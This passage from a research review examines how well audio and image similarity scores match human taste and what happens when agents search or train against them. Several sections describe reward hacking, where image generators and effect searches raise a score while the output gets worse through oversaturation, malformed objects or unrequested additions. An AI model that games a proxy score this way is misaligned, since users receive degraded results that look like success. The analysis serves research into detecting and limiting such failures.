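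The contrastive part of the loss is the usual CLAP objective with less weight on poorly rated pairs. The other part moves the cosine similarity toward the listeners' rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. On 2,405 new pairs, the rank correlation between the cosine similarity and the ratings rose from 0.280 to 0.457. This training used about 1/320 as much data as the original training.

Kendall's τ, which they also report, makes these numbers easier to interpret. Ignoring ties, the chance that the score orders two items the same way listeners do is (1 + τ)/2. The plain score had a τ of 0.192, so it would order about 60 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After training on ratings, τ was 0.320, or 66 percent.

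How well the CLAP score matches human ratings also depends heavily on which network computes it. *RELATE* reports 0.351 for LAION-CLAP and *Human-CLAP* reports 0.280, using different selections from the same ratings. In *CAF-Score* (2026), four CLAP-style networks with no training on ratings range from 0.224 to 0.457. The highest equals the result for Human-CLAP's own network, which was trained on ratings, although the test items may not be the same. The choice of network can therefore matter as much to an agent's developer as collecting ratings.

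All these tests include pairs that plainly don't match, but choosing between good candidates is harder. In *SonicCaps* (2026), listeners compared captions for the same clip. The difference in LAION-CLAP's scores for two captions correlated at −0.07 with the difference in listeners' ratings, so the score was useless for picking the better caption. A retrained network reached a correlation of 0.32. An agent has the reverse task of choosing among several sounds for one word, but its candidates are often just as close together.

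### One artist's hundred drawings

*Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, by Krol and McCormack, tests how well automatic judges can reproduce an artist's ranking of images. The artist's software makes abstract line drawings from 17 parameters. The artist made 1,500 pairwise comparisons among 100 drawings, and a rating system from competitive games turned the results into a ranking. The automatic judges were meant for evolutionary design, in which a program repeatedly keeps the best drawings, mixes their parameters and makes small random changes.

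One judge was CLIP-IQA, which scores an image against two opposite phrases. Krol and McCormack used "good design" and "bad design", a pair they had settled on by trial and error. If the image's cosines with these phrases are s₁ and s₂, then:

score = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Only the difference between s₁ and s₂ affects the result, so anything about the drawing that raises both cosines equally cancels out. This removes part of the b in the earlier formula. Krol and McCormack report that the method's inventors found its scores matched people's judgments much better than scores from a single phrase. Deng and colleagues used single words, so adding an opposite phrase might have improved their rankings of instruments too.

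Krol and McCormack's other judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). They showed it two drawings at a time and told it to act as an experienced art critic, describe each drawing, give a reason and pick a winner. The same rating system turned its 4,950 decisions into a ranking.

CLIP-IQA's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the artist's. The vision-language model's ranking had a nearly identical correlation, 0.80, but took about 16 minutes to produce, while CLIP-IQA's took less than a second. The best of four older measures, based on the complexity of the image, reached 0.43.

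This is far better than anything in the audio tests, but neither judge could find the artist's favorites. Krol and McCormack compared the top of each judge's ranking with the top of the artist's, dividing the number of drawings in both lists by the number in either. Both judges scored 0 for the top five, 0.05 for the top ten and 0.29 for the top twenty, which correspond to zero, about one and about nine shared drawings. Two unrelated rankings of 100 drawings would, on average, also share one drawing in the top ten, and four in the top twenty.

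The overall correlation can be this high because the set mixed curated drawings with random ones, many of them messy. A judge can get most of the order right by putting the messy drawings at the bottom. But an agent that returns only the highest-scoring result depends on the top of the ranking, which both judges got wrong.

The artist also tried using each judge to evolve new drawings. Changing the phrases for CLIP-IQA to "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" produced nothing that looked like an insect. The vision-language model responded better to instructions and found some drawings the artist could use, though it tended to drift toward dark, dense ones even when the instructions were to avoid them. The artist preferred it despite the almost identical correlations. This is one artist's experience with one program, but it shows that two scores can agree equally well with a user's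 ranking and differ greatly in how well the user can steer them.

### Agents that measure and agents that guess

An agent might avoid the weaknesses of a similarity score by measuring the sound directly, such as how much energy a vocal has below 500 hertz. *TOMORI* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested agents that could do this in REAPER, a program for recording and mixing music. The agents wrote code to change the project, and could inspect the result and revise it. They never heard the mix and received all information, including any audio measurements, as text.

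The test consists of 110 small edits to one song, each described in three ways. One instruction gives exact numbers: raise the band near 950 hertz on the left main microphone by 1 decibel. The next says that the microphone "was cut too much around 950 Hz" and asks for a little back. The last says only that it "sounds too hollow in the middle; restore some body". Wang and Li measured the distance between the agent's result and a reference edit, and compared it with the distance before the agent did anything:

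error reduction = max(0, 1 − distance after the edit / distance before the edit)

Three language models each attempted all 330 requests.

| Average error reduction | Exact numbers | Approximate wording | Intended sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.3% | 48.5% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.8% | 47.1% | 33.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 76.0% | 42.6% | 32.8% |

The agents could evidently operate the software, but they had difficulty turning the word "body" into a setting. When the request described only the intended sound, fewer than half of the edits were between 0.5 and 1.5 times as strong as the reference, and about 30 percent were above that range.

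The agents chose to measure the audio in only 7 of the 990 cases. Wang and Li therefore took 28 of the vaguest requests, mostly ones where the right setting depends on the signal, and told DeepSeek V4 Pro to measure before editing. It did so successfully every time, and the average number of tool calls rose from 11.0 to 18.9. But error fell by 17.2 percent, compared with 22.0 percent when they prohibited measurement, and the difference is too uncertain to show whether measuring helped or hurt. On five requests where the model had earlier chosen to measure, measuring appeared to move the sound in a better direction, but five cases are too few to be sure.

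Being able to check and revise also helped mainly with exact requests. When Wang and Li allowed only one submission, error reduction on a set of 36 edits fell from 85.4 to 61.3 percent for exact instructions, but only from 30.2 to 28.7 percent for vague ones. This makes sense if the missing information is about the user, because a measurement can show that the agent raised a band by 1 decibel but not how much "body" the user wanted.

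These figures overstate the failures in one respect, because the test, like the one by Schaffer and Singh, counts any difference from a single reference edit as error. Wang and Li acknowledge that an agent that restored the body differently might have pleased the client and still scored zero.

Some tools show users numbers that don't come from any measurement. Cameron and Blackwell (2026), in *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation*, examined their own synthesizer interface, in which the user types a description and a language model writes the settings. The interface places each sound in a space with seven dimensions, including brightness, roughness and warmth, and the user blends sounds by moving between their positions. The language model predicts each position from the words alone, before the synthesizer makes any sound.

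Cameron and Blackwell rendered 51 blends from three projects and measured their actual positions with models trained on listeners' ratings. The displayed positions were wrong by 0.49 to 0.65, on a scale where two random synthesizer sounds differ by 0.68. The region a user could reach in each project was only about 0.16 to 0.17 wide, so the error was about three times that width. Measuring the original sounds instead of predicting their positions would have cut the error to 0.275. The rest would have remained because blending the settings of two sounds doesn't produce a sound halfway between them.

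The quality of the predictions depended on the language model. For 52 timbre words, the larger of two models made predictions with an average correlation of 0.729 with the measured values, which shows that a language model can predict fairly well how words relate to sound. The smaller model's average correlation was 0.357, and its errors were larger than if it had always predicted the average sound. The interface looked the same with either model, so users had no way to tell how good the predictions were.

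They also issued 36 simple requests, such as "make it warmer". Twenty-seven produced no change larger than the random variation between two renderings of the same settings. Of the nine real changes, eight went in the requested direction. Every request handled by the smaller model failed because the program couldn't read the model's reply. The program then used the current position as the target, so it reported success without moving. Cameron and Blackwell had no participants, so the study doesn't show how often users would be fooled. But a singer who asks for more warmth and is told the request succeeded, when the vocal hasn't changed, might reasonably doubt their own hearing.

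### What better scores can do

People who favor acting on a score can reply that most of these results concern networks that were never trained on human ratings of how well a sound fits a text. The evidence that training on ratings helps is strong, and the gains have grown since Human-CLAP. In the XACLE Challenge of 2026, teams trained models on 7,500 rated pairs to predict how well listeners would say a text matched a clip. The organizers' baseline had a rank correlation of 0.334. Takano and Yoshida (2026), in *SPO-CLAPScore*, reached 0.614 with a score that is still the cosine of two embeddings. They adjusted ratings for each listener's average and spread, so that a habit of giving extreme marks would not distort the training. Tsutsumi, Tanaka and Shiota (2026), in *The TMU System for the XACLE Challenge*, replaced the cosine with a language model that takes in the audio, and reached 0.632.

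*Dahlia* (Koyama, Nishimaki and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. Its system asks a language model that can process audio to rate how well a clip matches a text from 0 to 10, then uses embeddings to correct the rating. On three sets of ratings it reached 0.651, 0.600 and 0.635, compared with 0.426, 0.461 and 0.507 for Human-CLAP. In one example, the text mentioned rattling plates but the clip sounded more like typing. Listeners rated the match 6.0, while plain CLAP scored it 9.2 and Dahlia scored it 6.03.

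Embeddings still contributed to this result. Without them, Dahlia's rank correlation on the *RELATE* ratings fell from 0.600 to 0.514. Asking the language model directly for a number gave a correlation of 0.392, slightly worse than the best plain CLAP score in the comparison. A developer who replaces a similarity score with a language model's rating will therefore not necessarily get more accurate scores.

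In these ratings, listeners judged whether a sound was present and in the right order, which people mostly agree about. None judged a taste quality, such as whether an equalized vocal had become warmer. The best reason to expect similar gains for timbre is the *MuseTimbre* result, where further training raised accuracy from 53 to 88 percent, but that task compared sounds with other sounds. Deng and colleagues propose training LAION-CLAP specifically on timbre. Training could plausibly repair the score for "warm," but this remains unproven until someone trains the model this way and tests it with listeners.

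The other reply is that a weak score can still filter out the worst results, as the click-rate requirement did in the banner study. Results on speech quality support this. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams predicted listeners' opinions of recordings that software had cleaned of noise. The best rank correlation was 0.779 for ratings of single recordings but only 0.487 for direct comparisons between two versions. The predictions picked the preferred version more reliably when listeners heard a larger difference. The artist's drawings show a similar pattern: both judges got the overall order mostly right but missed the favorites.

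Schaffer and Singh used a similarity score this way to filter the training examples they generated for mixing agents. They compared the embeddings of each recording before and after the edit and discarded the 5 percent of edits with the lowest similarity, to remove extremely unusual ones.

How well such a filter works depends on how closely the score agrees with people. Suppose an agent discards the lower-scoring half of its candidates. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves and are related in the simplest way, the reported correlations imply the following:

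| Score and task | Correlation with people | Share of the worst tenth discarded |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, taste words for instruments | 0.117 | 58% |
| LAION-CLAP, ordinary descriptions | 0.280 | 70% |
| Human-CLAP, ordinary descriptions | 0.457 | 82% |
| Dahlia, XACLE ratings | 0.651 | 93% |
| CLIP-IQA, one artist's drawings | 0.79 | 98% |

A filter that chose at random would discard 50 percent. The calculation is symmetrical, so the last column also gives the share of the best tenth that the filter keeps. With a correlation of 0.280, the agent would throw away 30 percent of the results people would have liked most. If it discarded only the lowest-scoring tenth, it would lose about 3 percent of the best results but remove only about 21 percent of the worst. Real failures may be easier to catch than this, because a badly clipped vocal is further from the rest than a bell curve would predict.

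## What happens when the score is pushed hard?

An agent relies only a little on the score when it discards the worst candidates, but far more when it searches for the best setting, because the singer then hears only the highest-scoring candidate.

### What selection can gain

Take the same simple model as before, in which scores and true quality follow bell curves with a correlation of r. Measure both in standard deviations, with the average candidate at zero. A candidate with a score of s then has an average quality of r × s. If the agent renders n random settings and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected quality of its choice is:

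expected gain = r × E[highest of n draws from a standard bell curve]

With 100 settings, the highest score averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is about 0.3 standard deviations if r is 0.12 and 1.5 if r is 0.6.

| Settings tried | Average highest draw | Gain if r = 0.12 | Gain if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
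| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.46 | 2.31 |

The lower correlation is close to LAION-CLAP's for taste words and instruments, and the higher one is close to that of the best retrained scores for ordinary descriptions of sounds. The figures are only illustrative, because the correlation for equalized vocals is unknown. A gain of 0.3 would put the chosen setting ahead of about 62 percent of random ones, and a gain of 1.5 ahead of about 93 percent.

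Trying 10,000 settings instead of 100 raises the gain by only about 50%, whereas doubling r doubles it. A singer who hears two random settings and picks the one they prefer gains 0.56, more than an agent with the weaker score gains from trying 10,000.

In practice, more searching can make the result worse. This formula rules that out because it assumes that r is the same for every candidate and that very large errors almost never happen.

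### Where the formula breaks

A correlation measured on one set of candidates may not hold for others. Listeners in the timbre studies rated ordinary instruments, but a search may produce a vocal with a huge boost at 300 hertz and a deep cut at 3 kilohertz, which is unlike anything they rated. The score may be much less accurate for such sounds. Wu and colleagues had this problem when they used a reward model trained mostly on faults in a single setting to score an agent's more complicated photo edits.

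Gradient descent makes such candidates more likely. Text2FX adjusts its settings at every step to raise the score, so its 600 steps can reach scores that thousands of random draws would miss. We therefore can't predict its gain by putting n = 600 into the formula.

The formula also fails if the score's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose r is 0.6 for ordinary settings, but one setting in a hundred produces a low rumble that the network matches strongly with "warm". A setting with the rumble always gets the highest score, and the singer would place it two standard deviations below average. The agent then does worse the more settings it tries:

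| Settings tried | Chance that at least one has the rumble | Expected quality without the fault | Expected quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.50 | −0.72 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.94 | −2.00 |

In this example, trying about ten settings works best. A listening test could easily miss the fault. If researchers asked people to rate 61 random settings, the number of instruments in Deng and colleagues' test, there would be a 54 percent chance that none of the settings had the rumble. The researchers would then correctly report a correlation of about 0.6, and a developer who relied on it would build a search that nearly always returned a setting with the rumble.

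### Image generators trained on a score

Detailed evidence of reward hacking in creative work comes from image generation, where researchers use reinforcement learning to retrain a generator so that its pictures earn higher scores. After hundreds of updates, the generator may make pictures unlike any that people rated when the score was developed.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several scores separately. One was HPSv2, a version of CLIP retrained on people's choices between pictures. Another used an object detector to check for the things named in the request, and a third used a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its request. Training on each score improved measures of the same kind but worsened others. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated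 pictures with less accurate objects. Training on the other two produced simple scenes that centered on the requested objects but scored lower for beauty.

Whichever score was pushed, the generator also produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues therefore collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one flawed, and checked how often each score ranked the clean picture higher. Counting a tie as half, the eight existing scores did so between 39 and 68 percent of the time. HPSv2 was close to chance at 53 percent, and the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. A vision-language model built for this check, with instructions the researchers had tuned on about 200 clean and flawed pictures, was right 80 percent of the time.

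Training on a flawed score can still improve the pictures overall. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate two sizes of generator, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, before and after training on HPSv2:

| GPT-4o's rating (0 to 1) | Small, before | Small, after | Large, before | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the request | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Realism | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
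| Beauty | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The small generator improved in every respect, but the large one, which started with better pictures, became less realistic. This may be because raising a score can only fix the faults that the score measures, and the large generator's pictures had fewer of those. If so, a search might improve a beginner's rough vocal but spoil one that an engineer has already balanced. However, GPT-4o's ratings are also a proxy.

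In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked another generator, FLUX.1-dev, during training. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the score also rose, but the pictures drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. A user who had asked for a "moody" photo might mistake that darkness for success.

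Other scores did not reliably reveal the damage. The generator trained on HPSv2 beat the untrained one on all three quality scores that Wang and colleagues had kept out of training, although its pictures tended to be oversaturated. Its results did fall on three tests of how well the pictures matched their requests, dropping from 61.3 to 58.8 out of 100 on the most detailed one. An agent that checks one score against another may therefore miss a fault that neither score penalizes.

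Training on a score can also make a generator add things that nobody requested. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2. After 500 steps, they asked it for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person, and the picture still received a high score. This is only one example, but they report that such scores often put too much weight on people, bright light, high contrast and sharp detail. Similarly, in audio, if recordings captioned "warm" often have a soft reverb, a search for warmth may add reverb that the singer didn't want.

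### Searching for a single picture

An agent that adjusts a vocal searches for one result without changing the network, unlike retraining, which changes a generator for every future request. The closest parallel in image generation is Hwang, Kim and Sung's *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025). They used a version of FLUX that turns a latent code, which is a long list of random numbers, into a picture in one step. They kept this generator fixed and adjusted the code for 500 steps to raise the picture's score, much as Text2FX adjusts an equalizer's settings.

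In one experiment, maximizing an aesthetic score without any limit on the code raised that score, while HPSv2 and ImageReward, two scores the search didn't use, steadily fell. The pictures developed cartoon-like flaws. So a search for a single result can produce reward hacking within a few hundred steps, without any retraining.

Hwang and colleagues got a different result when they maximized PickScore, which measures both a picture's quality and its match to the request. Without a limit, the search soon stopped making much progress, but they report no decline like the one with the aesthetic score. They say this is because raising PickScore serves much the same goal as the limits they tested, which also improve picture quality. But they judged all these results by other scores and did not have people rate the pictures.

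### From a latent code to an equalizer

A latent code in FLUX has 65,536 numbers, while Text2FX's equalizer has 18 parameters, each with a limited range. No equalizer setting can add a second singer or merge the voice with a trumpet. With less to adjust, the search also stops finding better scores sooner. Text2FX's loss soon settled, whereas the image generators' scores kept rising as their pictures got worse.

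Even within a limited range, a few decibels too much in the wrong band can make a vocal muddy, and the ranges must be wide enough for recordings that need a strong correction. To guard against misleading matches, Chu and colleagues shifted the recording in time by a random amount of up to 1.5 seconds at every step, so that the search would respond to the character of the sound rather than to particular content. Longer effect chains can go wrong in more ways, because distortion and pitch shifting can ruin a voice in ways that an equalizer can't.

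There is little direct evidence on parameter search, and the clearest comes from a test of FxSearcher. When Ki and colleagues removed its penalty for unpleasant sound, similarity to the request rose from 0.456 to 0.482, but listeners' ratings fell. The vocals and instruments also became louder on average and varied more in loudness. For speech, a recognition program's word error rate rose from 37.5 to 53 percent. The search did this damage even though it could adjust only ordinary effect settings. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely distinguished the two versions, choosing the one with the penalty 51.3 percent of the time.

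Their comparison between systems gives similar evidence. Text2FX had the highest similarity on speech, 0.527 compared with 0.447 for FxSearcher, but listeners rated it 1.2 points lower. This evidence is weaker because the two systems used different effects. Ki and colleagues also observe that the link between similarity and people's preferences weakens among high-scoring results. This can happen without reward hacking because those results have such close scores. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of 0.6 across all candidates drops to about 0.29 among the top-scoring tenth. The sign of reward hacking is that listeners like the result less as its score rises, which happened without the penalty.

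Neither Ki and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues had listeners rate the same search at different stages, such as after 10, 100 and 600 steps. Such a test would show whether an equalizer search for "warm" starts to do harm at some point, and how soon.

The danger may be greater for an agent trained with rewards, because training can push a score for thousands of steps even if every slider has a limit. *JarvisEvo* (2025), which describes an agent for Adobe Lightroom, names reward hacking as one of two main problems for such systems. It attributes the problem to a reward model that stays fixed while the agent keeps changing until it finds the model's weaknesses.

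### Combining scores

Combining scores helps when one penalizes flaws that the other doesn't. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 and the object detector together gave steadier gains than training on one alone. But the images still had oversaturated colors and malformed objects, because neither score reliably penalizes them.

Adding the purpose-built check for malformed objects helped more. For the large generator trained on HPSv2, GPT-4o's realism rating rose from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.55 before any training. The beauty rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, partly because the colors were less exaggerated. FxSearcher's penalty is a cruder version of the same idea. Both target a known fault, so a developer first has to find out what the search tends to get wrong.

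Adding up the available scores is less promising. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tried this with four scores that matched people's choices from 60 percent of the time (CLIP) to 88 percent (a preference model called HP). Their own method drops scores that start to cause visible damage and sets a separate target for each request. Human experts preferred its pictures to those from a weighted sum of all four scores 80 percent of the time, to those from the untrained generator 76 percent of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61 percent of the time. These comparisons are indirect, but they suggest that the weighted sum did worse than the best single score and perhaps no better than the untrained generator.

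Kao and colleagues replaced the single score with a weighted list of written criteria. They had a language model propose criteria from 256 pairs of pictures with known human preferences, then used a statistical fit to keep those that best predicted the preferences. When thirty people chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 requests, they picked the one from the generator trained on these criteria 44.8 percent of the time, versus 25 percent expected by chance. A list for vocals might include the criterion that every word stays clear, and a singer who disagreed with it could remove it, which is impossible with a single similarity score.

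### Comparing results in pairs

Wang and colleagues argue that training goes wrong partly because of how it uses scores. The usual method compares a group of pictures for the same request and calculates an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. Tiny differences that may be noise therefore change the generator as much as large ones. Wang and colleagues instead used a model that compares two pictures at a time, and rewarded each picture by the share of comparisons it won.

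This avoided the oversaturation and the dark drift, and raised the score for matching requests to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward. To find out why, Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. This made the dark drift much weaker but raised the score for matching requests only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of the gain in that score therefore came from using a better judge, while the change to win rates mainly made training more stable.

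Win rates limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, one picture that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65 under the usual method. With win rates and no ties, the top picture's advantage is always 1.53, however large its lead. This helps protect training against heavy-tailed errors. Win rates don't make small gaps matter less, though, since a lead of 0.001 still counts as a full win.

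Converting scores to win rates doesn't give this protection to an agent that searches for one vocal, because the setting with the highest score also has the highest win rate. The agent would return the same rumble. Pairwise comparison can help here only if a separate model or the singer listens to both versions and makes a new judgment.

*JarvisEvo* combines win rates with another safeguard. The agent rates its own edits and trains on those ratings. Between rounds of this training, it trains on people's ratings of edits to keep its judgment close to theirs. *JarvisEvo* reports an average lead of 18.95 percent over the image model Nano-Banana on measures of how well an edit preserves the photo, but that comparison doesn't show how much this safeguard contributed.

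### Limiting the size of an edit

Hwang and colleagues addressed this by keeping the latent code close to the random noise that the generator normally takes as input. Their limit checks that the code's numbers have the right average and spread and contain no regular pattern. With this limit, the search reached a higher aesthetic score than with the earlier limits they tested, and the scores it wasn't optimizing did not get worse.

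Limits on only the average and spread worked less well. In one demonstration, Hwang and colleagues started from a code arranged like a checkerboard. Three earlier limits corrected the overall spread of the code's numbers, but after 10,000 steps the checkerboard remained and the picture was still poor.

An ordinary cap on an equalizer has a similar weakness. If no band may move by more than 6 decibels, the search can still boost and cut alternate bands by 6 decibels each, which may sound hollow. Penalizing curves that differ from those people really use would make more sense, and the crowdsourced curves could supply the examples. Choosing only from existing presets, as TimberAgent does, is the strictest form of this limit, but it also rules out unusual settings that a particular singer might have loved. An agent should also match the loudness of its candidates before scoring them, so that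 the search cannot raise the score just by turning up the volume.

### Stopping early

Ba and colleagues' results give some idea of what an agent could gain by stopping sooner. They trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone and recorded how it and two preference scores, HPS and HP, changed:

| Training steps | CLIP similarity | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
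| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half of the gain in similarity with practically no damage. The last hundred steps added less than one percentage point of similarity and lowered HP by more than three. Knowing when to stop is difficult because CLIP similarity rose throughout. Ba and colleagues used a vision-language model to check for early signs of damage, and in a test on 200 samples, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts 90.5 percent of the time. Their examples were pictures with visible flaws, which are probably easier to recognize than a vocal that has become slightly too dark.

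A fixed stopping point, such as a similarity of 0.5 with "warm", would not solve the problem. Ba and colleagues found that the highest score a generator can reach differs between requests, and they argue that using the same target for every request causes reward hacking. It may be impossible to raise a thin recording of a high voice to 0.5 without damaging it, while a mellow recording may score above 0.5 before any editing.

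For a single vocal, the singer can decide when to stop. A singer could use the slider of snapshots to move back from the highest-scoring version to an earlier one that sounds better, though Yu and colleagues, who made the slider, did not test how often people would do so.

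## Do people mean the same thing by the same word?

Two singers with the same slider may stop it at different points, and the two listeners Sabin and colleagues compared would want it to run in different directions. Even a score that matched average opinion perfectly would fail people who use "warm" in a sense far from the average, so the number of such people matters.

### What the crowd agreed on

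Zheng and colleagues gathered 4,297 terms describing audio effects from 1,233 people: 324 for equalization, 2,861 for reverb and 1,112 for compression. A word used for all three effects counts three times. People used "cathedral" only for reverb and "chunky" only for equalization, but they used "warm" and "loud" for all three. Some words change meaning with the effect. A "hollow" equalizer setting usually lacks middle frequencies, but a "hollow" reverb can suggest a large space.

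These counts show which words people use, not whether they agree on them. To measure agreement for the equalizer, Cartwright and Pardo compared the curves that people had taught for the same word. They rescaled each curve so that only its shape mattered, then added up the variance around the average curve over all 40 frequency bands:

agreement score = ln(number of sessions) / total variance

"Tinny" ranked first with 0.294, followed by "pleasing", "low", "dry" and "metallic". "Warm" ranked tenth with 0.130. The next five most popular words ("cold", "soft", "loud", "happy" and "bright") were outside the top ten.

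"Warm" owes its place largely to its popularity, because the score rises with the number of sessions. With 57 sessions, the top of the fraction is 4.04, so the total variance must be about 31. The rescaling limits that variance to about 40, which it would reach if the curves canceled out completely. For N sessions and a total variance of V, the average correlation between two people's curves is therefore:

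r = (N × (1 − V/40) − 1) / (N − 1)

| Word | Sessions | Agreement score | Average correlation between two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinny | 11 or fewer | 0.294 | at least 0.77 |
| Deep | 6 | 0.164 | about 0.67 |
| Bright | 16 | below 0.130 | below 0.44 |
| Warm | 57 | 0.130 | about 0.2 |

An agent could give nearly everyone the same setting for "tinny", though the evidence for this comes from few sessions. For "warm", one person's curve has little in common with another's.

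Some of the disagreement is noise. When participants heard the same example twice in a session, the median correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.41. Different people also taught the same word on different instruments (a guitar, a piano or drums). But participants were often happy with their own curves. When asked, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether the finished slider captured what they had in mind, those who taught "bright" gave an average of 2.31 and those who taught "heavy" 2.36. Neither word was among the ten that participants agreed on most, so an equalizer can apparently produce what many people mean by "bright" even if no single setting suits them all.

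In *Semantic Music Production*, Moffat, De Man and Reiss (2022) tested whether words keep their meanings in other settings. They combined SocialFX with words from people who used free audio plug-ins on their own music, and with comments by students and experts on finished mixes. For each example, they measured how processing had changed 960 features of the sound, reduced these to six numbers and computed the same agreement score. "Distant" and "clear" scored well across the three collections, and "bright" less well. "Warm" and "dark" scored very high within SocialFX but lower across all three.

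The high scores within SocialFX may partly reflect its design, since participants heard only four recordings and fairly mild effects. Moffat and colleagues compared the average change for each word between collections and found no strong correlations. They also concluded that a "warm" equalizer differs greatly from a "warm" distortion.

These results bear on Schaffer and Singh's argument that an agent can learn recipes from the consistent language of the studio. In the comments on mixes, more experienced listeners did agree more with one another, as Moffat and colleagues note. But engineers may not mean the same thing by a word as the user does, so a standard studio recipe for "warm" could be wrong for a singer at home. Seetharaman and Pardo compared the crowd's equalizer curves with the presets of the same name in Adobe Audition and Ableton Live. The best match, for "dark", had a correlation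 of 0.44, and the worst, for "funky", −0.16. The two programs' "clear" presets also differed from each other.

### Predicting a spread of settings

Most systems that turn words into settings return one answer. In *One Prompt, Many Sounds*, Stylianou, Francombe and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict the whole range of settings that different people would choose. They worked with the audio company Bang & Olufsen, whose loudspeakers let the user adjust the sound by moving a point around a square. Moving the point sideways raises or lowers the bass and treble together relative to the middle frequencies, and moving it up or down changes the balance between bass and treble. Each adjustment goes up to 6 decibels either way.

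The researchers asked 20 people about listening experiences they had enjoyed or disliked, wrote 120 requests based on the answers, and paired each request with a suitable recording. Eleven listeners chose the point on a square that they thought best fitted each request. Their choices clustered tightly for some requests but scattered across the square for others, such as "The sound is very rough". Measured scatter was more than a hundred times larger for the most ambiguous request than for the clearest one.

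Language models then predicted the listeners' points from the text alone. One version received an expert's list of words and positions, in which "warm" meant a full tilt toward the bass. Another looked up similar requests and all 11 listeners' answers to them, generated 11 guesses and picked one at random. Stylianou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5 mini, on 60 of the requests plus reworded copies, and kept 30 requests for the final test.

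They scored the predictions with the Kantorovich distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that the model's points would have to move to match the listeners' points. Suppose six of ten listeners want a boost of 4 decibels and the other four want a cut of 4. A model that always predicts no change, the midpoint, has a distance of 4. One that always predicts the boost has a distance of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, because four-tenths of its points must move 8 decibels. A model that predicts the boost 60 percent of the time and the cut 40 percent has a distance of zero.

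Every method came significantly closer to the listeners' answers than random guessing did. The fine-tuned model had the lowest median distance, but its lead over models that were only given examples was not statistically significant. Stylianou and colleagues suspect that 11 answers per request are too few to capture the range of answers in a larger population.

They ran no listening test of the predicted settings, and they acknowledge that imitating people's choices is different from satisfying a new user. In the example with ten listeners, an agent that draws one setting at random from the perfectly predicted spread gives a user the right one 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. An agent that always applies the boost is right 60 percent of the time even though its distance is much worse, so a better distance doesn't guarantee a better single result. The spread is more useful before the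 agent chooses a setting. If the predictions form one tight cluster, a single attempt will probably suit most people. If they form two, the agent can ask the user about the difference or play a clip from each.

### Liking a sound and calling it warm

Psychologists can measure how much of taste people share by having each participant rate the same items twice, some time apart. If everyone rates one item higher than another, that difference is shared taste. If one person rates an item higher than others do both times, that difference is private taste. Any change between the two sessions counts as error.

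Hönekopp, who introduced this method, found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgments of attractive faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks, with a week between sessions. Among those told to follow their own taste, private taste accounted for 36 to 44 percent of the stable variation in ratings of faces and 74 to 79 percent for artworks. The higher figure in each range includes a person's general tendency to rate high or low as part of taste.

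*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about architecture and artworks. Chamberlain's *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (2022) gives the levels of agreement in that study as 66 percent for faces, 29 percent for landscapes, 12 percent for architecture and 8 percent for art. These figures measure agreement between observers, so they are not directly comparable with the shares above. The pattern also appeared when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a favorite image on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018). The order of faces and landscapes is less certain, because a twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, found that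 preferences were more similar for scenes than for faces. The twin study also found that preferences differed most for abstract images.

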